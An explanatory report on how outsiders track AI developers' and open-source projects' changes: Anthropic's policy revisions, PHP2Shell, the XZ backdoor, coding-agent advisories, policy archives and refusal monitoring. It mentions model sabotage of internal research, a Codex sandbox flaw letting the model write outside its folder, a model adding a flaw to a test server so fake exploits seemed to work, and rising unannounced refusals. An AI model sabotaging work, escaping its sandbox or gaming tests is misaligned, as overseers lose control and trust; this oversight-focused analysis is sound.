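In the old footnote, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the new one, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded any employee who has access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. Anthropic calls these employees "sophisticated" insiders because of their access, regardless of their skill. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the groups that the standard covers, so a reader who skipped the footnote would have missed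 the change.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its version history page, published a redline, and gave its reasons in the changelog. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting round safeguards) than from theft. It also argued that the few employees who might be capable of theft did not add much risk. For AI research, it was mainly concerned that a model might sabotage work inside the company.

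One outside critic thought the revision might be a large one, because Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees had the relevant access. If most technical staff had it, the standard no longer covered theft by most of them. The standard still covered criminal groups, but they often break in by taking over an employee's account, so the critic doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against them without meeting the old standard. The critic also argued that ASL-3 security had to be enough for every model up to the ASL-4 threshold, including some far more capable than Opus 4.

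Anthropic's earlier plans make the exclusion look even wider. In October 2024, it described a system in which nobody would have permanent, high-privilege access to the weights. Staff would request temporary access, which a colleague would have to approve. Under the new footnote, everyone entitled to request access would count as a sophisticated insider. But the system would also make theft harder, so Anthropic's actual security may have been better than its revised standard required.

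The timing raised another suspicion. Under its policy, Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security, or an equivalent interim measure, once it could no longer rule out that a model needed it. The critic wondered whether the company had failed to meet the old standard and rewritten it to avoid being in breach, but also listed some innocent explanations. Another commenter added that a company can learn more about a risk as it approaches and honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. Internal records could separate these possibilities:

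| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was in breach of the old standard | A decision before 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, a security assessment showing a gap, and no interim measures |
| It met the old standard for a while, by means too costly to keep up | A plan for interim measures, which the policy required executives to share with the board |
| A late assessment found a gap, which it covered temporarily | An assessment from shortly before 14 May, followed by such a plan |
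| It decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after changing the standard | A decision dated between 14 and 22 May |
| It had concluded that the old standard was stricter than necessary | Drafts or threat analyses from before anyone found a gap |

All five explanations predict a revision shortly before the launch, when the standard began to matter in practice, so the date is weak evidence for any one of them. Version 2.1 is slightly more informative. Anthropic had published it just six weeks before the revision and left the old footnote unchanged, so something in between probably prompted the change. That could have been a failed assessment or the first serious attempt to apply the standard to a real model.

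The policy provided for public summaries of Anthropic's capability and safeguards reports, and for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures. A review that checked the dates of the decision and the security assessment could settle much of the dispute without revealing how the company protects its weights.

Whatever the motive, a revision eight days before a launch leaves outsiders little time to object. The critic considered this a reason to discourage all late weakenings, even justified ones. The other commenter was sympathetic and suggested that companies set a public comment period before a change takes effect.

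### The end of the pause commitment

The main change in version 3.0, the end of the pause commitment, was easy to find and openly debated from the start. Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy on 24 February 2026 in a blog post that discussed the old policy's shortcomings. Zhu found that the post did not mention many other changes.

In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. Later versions of the policy began with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. From October 2024, however, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

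Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts with recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic kept a smaller set of commitments that apply whatever its competitors do, including its existing ASL-3 protections. It moved the goal of protecting model weights from state-level thieves to the recommendations and removed the language implying that it would pause. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and regular Risk Reports that cover some models used only inside the company.

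Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also thought the old policy had given staff a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could halt the company's work.

The critics objected to what Anthropic had led people to believe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the company broke promises others had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety.

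Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". But Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the policy's first version and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments, and that this deserved criticism. He still considered the new policy an improvement, because fixing precise thresholds years in advance had worked badly.

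The footnote supports Anthropic to some extent, since the old commitment was never unconditional, but version 3.0 did more than state an old exception openly. The exception applied only when a competitor had reached a threshold or was about to, and thezvi points out that Anthropic is now willing to reach a threshold first. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements that it might relax, and now begins with weaker ones that it might strengthen.

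Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's obligation to pause, but it did not rule out pausing or reduce the safeguards already in use. Five weeks later, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Losing the obligation still makes its behaviour substantially harder for outsiders to predict. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

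Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but became more favourable after studying the policy. They compare three options for Anthropic. The first was to keep the commitment and actually pause, which would have meant falling behind. The second was to keep the commitment and use the exception when the time came, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding. The third was to withdraw the commitment openly, explain why and offer more transparency in exchange. They prefer the third because a promise that a company will not keep misleads the people who rely on it. They also worry that other developers will copy the withdrawal without the added transparency.

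Even thezvi agrees that withdrawing a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently, and considers it much better than changing the policy just before a release. But he insists that Anthropic should still lose trust for it. Habryka similarly thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

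How much the withdrawal matters depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, so for them the withdrawal was a small loss and made the policy more honest. The loss is greater for someone who thought the promise had a real chance of holding. Either way, readers should now put less weight on Anthropic's new commitments, since it has shown that it will withdraw one when circumstances change. Its openness is good evidence that it is candid about its current intentions, but little evidence of whether the new policy will make its models safer.

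The candour also came late. According to Thomas, many employees could follow early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. These discussions were not yet a decision, and the board approved the final version only shortly before publication. In the thirteen months before publication, Anthropic issued versions 2.1 and 2.2, which both still contained a commitment to pause training if its security fell short. Nobody outside could have learned from either revision that staff were already considering a policy without that commitment.

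## Commit histories, from open-source security to AI developers' public code

Open-source projects usually reveal much more of their work than AI developers do. Anyone can read the code and compare each commit with the maintainers' description of it. Researchers have used this access to measure how well projects disclose security fixes. Their methods also help in studying AI developers, who publish some code and models.

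### From a fix to an advisory

A security fix normally becomes public in stages. A maintainer commits it to the project's repository. The project then includes it in a numbered release that users can install, and may describe it in a release note. A vulnerability database also publishes an advisory that identifies the flaw and the affected versions. Many companies rely on automated tools that read these databases, so they may not learn that they need to update until the advisory appears.

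In *Open or Sneaky?*, Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams (2021) timed these stages. They collected 4,377 advisories from seven package ecosystems, the public collections of reusable code for languages such as Python and JavaScript. They could match a fix to its release for 2,001 advisories. The median delay between fix and release was under 4 days, but a quarter of the releases took at least 20. They could compare release and advisory dates for 3,655 advisories, which appeared a median of 25 days after the release.

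Two of the researchers also read the release notes for a random sample of 350 advisories. Some projects had issued a fix in several versions at once, so the sample contained 499 cases. A release note documented the fix in 61.5% of cases. Another 27% had no release note, and the other 11% had one that didn't mention the fix.

| Ecosystem | Median days from fix to release | Cases with a note documenting the fix |
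|---|---|---|
| Composer (PHP) | 1 | 59% |
| Go | 6 | 65% |
| Maven (Java) | 13 | 41% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 | 56% |
| NuGet (.NET) | 3 | 67% |
| pip (Python) | 6 | 83% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 3 | 66% |

The 61.5% includes 44 cases in which the note only linked to the code change or summarised it, in words such as "Remove unnecessary escape in Regex". The researchers recognised these as security fixes because they had the advisory, but an ordinary reader probably would not. Without those cases, the share falls to 53%. Only 40% of all cases had a note that used the word "security" or "vulnerability".

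The sample also contains only flaws that someone eventually reported to a database. It leaves out flaws that projects fixed without telling anyone, so the share of all security fixes that projects document is probably lower still.

Even so, when a project published a note for a security release, it documented the fix 85% of the time. A reader who finds no security fix in such a note can therefore be fairly confident that the release did not contain one that the maintainers knew about. AI developers' release notes seldom mention safety at all, so the absence of a safety change from them is much weaker evidence that none was made.

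Imtiaz and colleagues also examined 44 releases that came at least 20 days after the fix. In 27 of these, the advisory appeared only after the release, which suggests that the maintainers saw no need to hurry because the flaw was not yet public. But in 14 of the 27, a commit message or bug tracker discussion had already described the change as a security matter. Anyone watching the repository could have learned of the flaw weeks before users could install the fix.

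### Why maintainers stay silent and how others find out

Some maintainers avoid this problem by publishing a silent fix, a security repair that the commit message does not identify as one. They may explain it only when users have had time to update. Maintainers do this to protect users, but it also lets a project hide embarrassing flaws. A silent fix that is soon followed by an advisory was probably meant to protect users. If years pass without an advisory, the maintainers either concealed the flaw or never realised that they had fixed a security flaw.

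Researchers find silent fixes by training a program on commits known to repair vulnerabilities and many ordinary commits. The program learns which patterns of added and removed code distinguish the two groups. It then scores each new commit, and people read the highest-scoring ones first. This works even when the commit message doesn't mention the vulnerability, because the program analyses the code. Security fixes are also often small. Imtiaz and colleagues summarise earlier research that found the median fix changed seven lines.

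*Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Zhou et al., 2021) describes one such program, VulFixMiner. Given a random security fix and a random other commit, it ranked the fix higher 81% of the time for Java and 73% for Python. A person who read the highest-ranked commits, up to 5% of all changed lines, would have found 49% of the fixes. The researchers also checked 82 commits by hand and found that 29 (35%) were previously unrecorded security fixes. More recent studies, including *From LLMs to Agents* (2025) and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026), test language models on the same task.

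False alarms limit what anyone can conclude from these programs. In an invented example, 50 of a project's 10,000 commits are security fixes, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other commits. It would flag 45 real fixes and about 498 ordinary changes, so only one flagged commit in twelve would be a security fix. This is good enough for someone who plans to check each candidate, but it would be a serious mistake to count all 543 as security fixes and accuse the project of hiding them.

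Attackers can now check a candidate with much less effort. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, points out that a small, clean fix can reveal a flaw very precisely. Maintainers used to be able to hide such a fix among other changes, but language models can read diffs without the fatigue that limits people.

At the end of April 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Kim also sent patches to the mailing list for Linux networking code, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). The people handling the report agreed to an embargo, a period of secrecy, until 12 May. On 7 May a programmer known as SiCk published a working attack on one of the flaws. The embargo covered the explanation of that flaw, but the fix was already public. SiCk's *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026) explains that the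 attack came from the public fix commit and not from a leak. "Anyone can read code commits," SiCk remarked, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, which also reports that SiCk had not known about the embargo.

In August 2026 the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy published a fix for a web library in the language OCaml. The flaw let visitors request files outside the folder a website meant to share. Willison (2026) reports that within about ten minutes Madhavapeddy's own site was receiving attempts at this kind of attack. Automated scanners try similar requests on websites all the time, so the timing may be partly coincidence. But Madhavapeddy showed that the attack was easy to work out. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that an AI model wrote a working attack in under a minute from only a vague description.

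As one remedy, Imtiaz and colleagues recommend preparing the fix in a private copy of the repository and publishing it together with the release. However, on GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, developers cannot run a project's normal automated tests in these private copies, according to tl;dr sec. The public history also shows outsiders only the finished fix, without the work that led to it.

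### The PHP fixes of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell. The more serious one could occur when a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment. PHP could then leave a piece of data half finished and later treat it as complete, which let an attacker run their own code on the server.

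The maintainers had known about the problem for two years. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says a developer found the first signs of it in 2024 while fixing another problem uncovered by an outside audit. Nobody could show a way to exploit it. Every possible fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" in how the team made decisions and in its lack of resources. An outsider who saw no fix in the commit history could not have known whether the team had overlooked the flaw or was still arguing about it.

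AI-assisted research ended the delay. According to Pearlman's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July 2026. Twelve days later it reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. One of the 2024 auditors writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that the code had not changed in the meantime but had become cheaper to examine.

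The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that a researcher named Anand used a language model to turn a published fix for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working attack in half an hour. This used to take experienced specialists days. Anand also argues that when several honest teams find the same flaw within two weeks, others may have found it and kept quiet, and thinks this undermines the usual practice of keeping flaws secret for 90 days.

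PHP's maintainers kept their fix private for as long as they could. According to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, the team opened a private advisory on 27 August and a proposed fix on 25 September, and the final commit is dated 18 October. The fix touches 390 files because code throughout PHP relied on the old behaviour. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) reports that a release manager then published all the changes in a single operation at 13:35 UTC on 21 October. The advisory followed at 14:00.

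These dates show how a commit history can mislead someone measuring delays. Imtiaz and colleagues measured from the date of the fix commit, which is sensible when maintainers commit in public. For PHP, that method gives a delay of three days between fix and release. But attackers had no public commit to study until 25 minutes before the advisory, and the maintainers had known of a working attack for 71 days. If more projects prepare fixes in private, commit dates will become less reliable for measuring how long users were exposed and how quickly maintainers responded.

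The secrecy failed on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Pearlman adds that Calif published a video of its own attack by mistake, and that on the morning of the release the software supplier Chainguard published ready-to-run copies of PHP that already contained the fix. PHP brought its release forward by a day.

Some people may have known of the flaws even earlier. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release and three days before the leak. The security company OffSeq runs decoy servers to attract attackers. Its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix, after the leak had begun. Both records are of attempts, and the release managers said on the PHP podcast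 that they had seen no sign that anyone had succeeded before the release.

AI did not make the flaws easy to exploit once the fix was public. Ten hours after the release, Taylor (2026) found in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* that the supposed attacks circulating on GitHub failed against an ordinary installation of PHP. Some had appeared to work only because a language model had added another flaw to the test server. In *I want my Wednesday back*, Luitjes (2026) examined the best attack then available. It needed the exact version of PHP, and four requests in a row had to reach the same process on the server. Luitjes estimated that attacking an unknown website could take 50,000 attempts, which at ten seconds each is almost six days of very noticeable traffic.

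Two days after Luitjes's article, a security firm observed an attacker who had avoided most of this work. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), the attacker selected 240 firewalls of one brand that ran the same version of PHP, and took full control of 25 of them by combining the new flaws with one in Linux. Investigators found Claude Code installed on the attacker's systems, and the style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them.

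The attack came four days after the fix. Nobody knows how long the attack would have taken without AI, or whether the attacker had learned of the flaws from the published fix, the leak or independent research. There is much stronger evidence that AI shortened the search for the flaw, since people had known about the problem for two years without finding a way to exploit it. Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that website owners had largely averted a wave of mass attacks.

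The October fix was also incomplete. PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them came from a gap in the earlier fix. A commit labeled as a fix is good evidence that the maintainers tried to repair a flaw, but someone still has to test whether the repair works.

### Scoring a repository's security practices

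Most people who depend on open-source code have no time to read its commits. In November 2020, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group under the Linux Foundation, launched Scorecard, a tool that automates some of the checking. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) describes 18 practices that the tool scores, each from 0 to 10. Among other things, the tool checks whether someone reviews code before the project accepts it, and whether the project protects its main branch from unapproved changes, publishes instructions for reporting flaws, and is actively maintained.

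Each practice also has a weight, according to how risky it is to neglect: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. The overall score is the weighted average:

overall score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

If the tool cannot tell whether a project follows a practice, it records −1 and leaves that practice out of the average. Suppose a project scores 8 for code review (weight 7.5), 10 for its security policy (weight 5) and 0 for its licence (weight 2.5), while the tool cannot assess its branch protection (weight 7.5):

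(7.5 × 8 + 5 × 10 + 2.5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 7.3

If the tool counted the missing result as a failure, the score would drop to 4.9. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) therefore reports the share of missing results separately when it compares research software with Apache Software Foundation projects. The median score was 2.9 for research software and 3.9 for the Apache projects.

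A low score may also reflect a project's age or size. The "Maintained" score depends on recent commits and on whether maintainers respond to bug reports. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 75.9% of Python packages had a "Maintained" score of 0. Some of those projects are probably abandoned, but a small program that does one thing well may need no changes for months.

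*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) found that JavaScript and Python packages with higher overall scores for security practices had more reported vulnerabilities. The scores explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in the number of reports.

The result makes more sense once we separate the flaws that exist from those that people report:

reported flaws = existing flaws × share that someone finds and reports

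Suppose project A has 100 flaws and people report 5% of them, while project B has 40 and people report half. Project B has 20 reported flaws and project A has 5, although project B's code is much safer. Popular projects attract more researchers, and a clear reporting policy makes it easier for researchers to report what they find. Popular projects may also have more people to improve their security practices, so popularity could raise both the score and the number of reports.

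*Assumptions to Evidence* (2025), a later study, measured something closer to what users care about. It obtained scores for 146,951 JavaScript repositories and counted their open vulnerabilities, the known ones that a project has not yet dealt with. As expected, wider adoption of the practices was associated with about five fewer open vulnerabilities. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since careful projects may well have more flaws on record because people look for them, but fewer still open because people act on the reports.

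PHP shows why the time a project takes to repair reported flaws is a better measure of its practice than the number of flaws it publishes. Its security team published 15 numbered vulnerabilities between July and the October release, and also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Seven critical flaws followed in November. The October flaws had been in the code for more than a decade, and users were safer once people had found and repaired them, so these counts don't show that PHP became much more dangerous in 2026. The two-year delay in repairing a reported flaw does reflect badly on PHP.

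### When a release differs from its repository

Checking a repository reveals little if users receive code that differs from what is in it. On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, reported a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression programs that most versions of Linux include. He had noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. On some systems, the backdoor would have let its author run commands through the login service without a password.

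A contributor using the name Jia Tan had helped the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. Jia Tan committed the malicious code to the public repository, disguised as damaged files for testing the compression software. The instructions that extracted this code and added it to the program were in the packages that users downloaded for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The crucial line of those instructions was not in the repository, so someone who read every commit would have seen some odd test files but not what activated them.

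The differences did not look suspicious because release packages of this kind often contain files missing from the repository. Maintainers generate these files when preparing a release so that users need fewer tools to install it. The commit history was also little help in judging Jia Tan, whose regular and mostly useful commits looked like those of a conscientious maintainer. Scorecard would have counted them as evidence that the project was active.

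Reproducible builds let people check whether a released program matches its source code. Compiling a program normally produces slightly different files each time, because the process adds details such as the date. Developers can remove these differences so that anyone using the same source code, tools and instructions gets an identical file. If independent people build the program and their files match the official one, it very probably came from that source.

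However, if people had rebuilt XZ from the downloaded package, they would have reproduced the backdoor and the files would have matched. To detect it, they would have had to build from the public repository, or compare the package with the repository and explain every extra file. Neither check would have exposed a backdoor that was entirely in the repository, so someone would still have had to read the code.

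### AI developers' own repositories

AI developers also publish code, most visibly for coding agents. In 2025 OpenAI published the source code and commit history of Codex's command-line program. Anthropic's public repository for Claude Code had a changelog and a place to report bugs, but not the source code.

Both companies publish security advisories for these agents, and some concern the controls meant to limit what an agent can do. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed a fault in Codex's sandbox, the barrier that confines the agent to the folder where the user started it (CVE-2025-59532). In versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, the model could name a different folder and Codex would treat it as permitted, so the agent could write files there. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.39.0. Anthropic disclosed that versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user confirmed that they trusted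 the project (CVE-2025-59536).

Such advisories are much more specific than most of what AI developers publish about safety. Readers learn which control failed, in which versions, and when the company fixed it. For Codex, they can also read the diff between the vulnerable and fixed versions and judge whether the fix addresses the cause. To judge a fix in Claude Code, they have to test both versions or take apart the packaged program.

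The number of advisories is a poor basis for comparing the two companies, for the same reason that it is a poor measure of PHP. Security researchers examine popular coding agents intensively, and a less popular agent may have no advisories because no one has looked for flaws. A more informative comparison is how long each company took to fix a flaw after learning of it, if the advisory or the researcher says when the company learned.

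Developers also have less reason to wait long before explaining a flaw in a coding agent that updates itself. The usual argument for waiting is that users need time to install the fix. With automatic updates, most users may have it within days, and the developer can explain the flaw soon afterwards.

The argument for publishing an advisory is weaker for a hosted service such as ChatGPT or the Claude website, because the company fixes flaws on its own servers and users have nothing to install. A flaw can therefore be introduced and fixed without any public record. An advisory record that covers only downloadable programs leaves out the products that most people use.

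Scorecard has a related weakness with company repositories, because its code review check looks for reviews that took place in public. If a company reviews changes internally and then copies the result to GitHub in one large commit, as OpenAI appears to do with the Model Spec, the tool may find no reviews even if several people examined every line. A high score also applies only to the public code, not to the private systems that train and serve the models.

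Developers also publish some of their tests. OpenAI's simple-evals repository contains the code for HealthBench, the health test for which OpenAI later corrected GPT-6 Astra's results. In July 2025 OpenAI said there that it would stop adding new models and results but would continue to host the code for HealthBench and two other tests. A test that is no longer updated can still be useful, because scores are comparable only if the questions and grading stay the same. It becomes less useful as models learn to handle its questions or encounter them in training.

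OpenAI attributed the wrong HealthBench scores to a misconfiguration, which could have been in the settings for its own run rather than in the code it publishes. Outsiders could not find such a mistake by reading the commits to the public test. They could run the test themselves and see whether they got a similar score, but only if OpenAI offered them the same version of the model.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, leave a fuller record. Most developers publish them on Hugging Face, a website that stores each model in a Git repository. The commit history shows when someone replaced a weight file, and the file's hash shows whether two people have the same version. Researchers can also download the files from a particular commit and compare the old and new versions long after the change.

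A diff of the weights is still unreadable, but the repository also contains short text files that affect how the model behaves. One of them, the chat template, formats the conversation for the model and may include a default system prompt. If a developer edits that prompt, anyone can see exactly which words changed. The edit does not affect people who run the model with their own template, so the diff does not show what all users experience.

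Model developers often fail to explain changes to the weights. Ajibode and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language models and found 148 ways of naming versions. About 41% of the changes to weight files appeared in neither the version name nor the documentation. The researchers also found no significant difference between major and minor versions in the kinds of change they contained, so a user can't assume that an update from 1.0 to 1.1 is small.

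These figures cover a very large, mixed group that includes hobbyists and students, so they are not a fair estimate for a leading AI company. They do show that a public Git history does not lead people to document their changes, although it makes unexplained changes easy to detect.

The study also traced the 52,227 models to only 299 base models, which others had adapted. Thousands of ordinary programs may similarly depend on one package, but each can usually adopt a fix by installing the package's new version. If a base model's developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests more often, the adapted copies keep their old weights. Their owners would have to repeat the adaptation on the new version, and the base model's commit history does not show whether any did.

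Reproducible builds have no practical equivalent for most of these models. To rebuild the weights, outsiders would need the training data, the code and a lot of computing power. Even then, small numerical differences between machines could produce slightly different weights. A matching hash proves that users have the file the developer uploaded, but not that the developer trained the model as the documentation describes.

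The public history of an open-weight model usually begins on the day its developer uploads the finished files. By then the developer has chosen the training data, compared many intermediate versions and decided which test results were good enough. If a safety test failed, the record of the failure, and of whether the team retrained the model or released it anyway, is in a private repository.

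## How outsiders archive records and detect unannounced changes

Outsiders can track a developer's changes without relying on the history it chooses to keep. They can save dated copies of its public documents and compare them to see what it has rewritten. They can also ask its models the same questions at intervals and compare the answers, which can reveal changes the developer never wrote down.

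### Saving and comparing documents

Anyone who monitors documents first has to choose which pages to follow. Safety frameworks, system cards and usage policies are obvious candidates, but a developer may also make a promise in a blog post or on a page about its values, where few people would notice if the promise disappeared.

A program then downloads each page on a schedule. If a sentence appears and vanishes between two downloads, the archive will not contain it. When a developer moves a page, the program may receive an error or save the company's home page as the new version. The program usually cannot get into portals that require an account. Some websites show different text in different countries, so a copy made in Germany may not match what a reader in California sees. No archive can recover a version that the developer withdrew before the first download. For instance, only people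 who had already saved the early versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework can compare them with the current one.

Next, the program computes a hash of each copy, a code that changes if the file is edited, as Zhu did for the collected safety frameworks. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since then, but not that the developer ever published the text. An archive that controls both the file and the hash could replace both. The copy is more convincing if the archive immediately publishes the hash somewhere it cannot edit, or if an independent archive saved the same text.

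Most differences between two copies are trivial, so trackers try to filter those out. On 23 May 2026 the commercial tracker ConductAtlas detected a change to OpenAI's Usage Policies that affected only the page's language menu, and rated it low severity. Filters can also hide changes that matter. For a March 2026 version of one privacy policy, ConductAtlas counted 73 modified passages but displayed the label "No material change detected". The label may be correct, because reformatting can alter many passages without changing their meaning. If it is wrong, people who rely on it will miss the change. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the changes the filter discards, as well as judge the ones it keeps.

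### Open Terms Archive and Watchtower

Open Terms Archive, a public project that records companies' terms, has followed 12 generative AI services since 11 November 2025. A server in Bremen checks 56 of their documents twice a day. The collection is meant to show how providers regulate the use of their products, so it is more informative about rules for customers than about developers' tests for dangerous capabilities.

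An earlier collection, Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, covered 48 services and 141 documents. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, started it in September 2023, and volunteers later took it over. It ended on 1 December 2025. At least 36 of its services are not in the newer collection, so anyone who wants a continuous record of them has to find another archive.

Volunteers can write memos explaining significant changes and repair the tracking when the program stops capturing a document. But Open Terms Archive leaves much of the interpretation to others. Its page for the current collection lists coverage and reuse of the data, such as by researchers at the University of Bremen, but no findings.

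The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded in 2024 whose campaigners are mostly unpaid volunteers, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that lists changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. In March 2025 the group reported that Anthropic had removed from its website the commitments on safe AI that it made to the Biden administration in 2023. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The deletion was therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had abandoned the commitments.

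Anthropic now archives its voluntary commitments page itself, with one version for each half-year since January 2025. These versions let readers compare one year with the next, but they are too infrequent to show when Anthropic removed a particular sentence.

The Midas Project describes several of Watchtower's cases in its own newsletter. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, links to a full analysis of each case but does not say how often the group checks the documents or mention any outside reviewer. In practice, the companies and other critics test the group's judgements by disputing them in public.

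In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and wrote in the system card that this was its first launch treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of omitting safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework requires at that level. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test for this and was relying on indirect ones.

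Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who read the documents and replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Fortune later changed the article's headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim. The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised, not about what the documents said, so a better archive could not have settled the dispute.

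### Scoring companies when evidence is missing

Sixteen companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the companies' own publications to judge whether they had kept the commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to model weights. They collected evidence up to the end of 2024 and did not use leaks or news reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

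The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. The researchers gave a company a zero for an indicator whenever they did not find enough public evidence. A zero can therefore mean that the company did nothing, that it did the work privately, or that the researchers missed a document.

A zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some commitments than for others. The companies had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests, so a missing report breaks that promise. But they had not promised to publish their security arrangements, so although only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats, other companies may run one and have good reasons not to disclose it.

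Protection of model weights had the lowest average score of any commitment, and 11 companies scored zero on it. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results. The higher figure cannot be right, because no company satisfied all three of the commitment's indicators. The five companies that scored above zero could therefore have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%.

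The scoring is also inconsistent when a commitment doesn't apply to a company. Many companies received full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce them, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. But companies that mostly do not develop models could score zero for protecting model weights. The totals therefore reflect a mix of conduct, disclosure and the nature of a company's business. The individual scores are more useful because Wang and colleagues published a source and a justification for each.

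### Asking a model the same questions repeatedly

To look for changes that developers never describe, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, which records what AI models refuse to repeat. They chose 421 topics, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list of public issues and 20 from research on Chinese censorship. They then collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on them and kept the text of each page fixed, so that edits to the pages could not change the results.

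Every two weeks, AI Watchman prompts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, along with a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to repeat each page, and counts the refusals. It gives DeepSeek the pages in both English and Chinese. Once a week, it also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate program that flags harmful text.

OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less often, and the results confirmed this. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. Other changes were unannounced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards.

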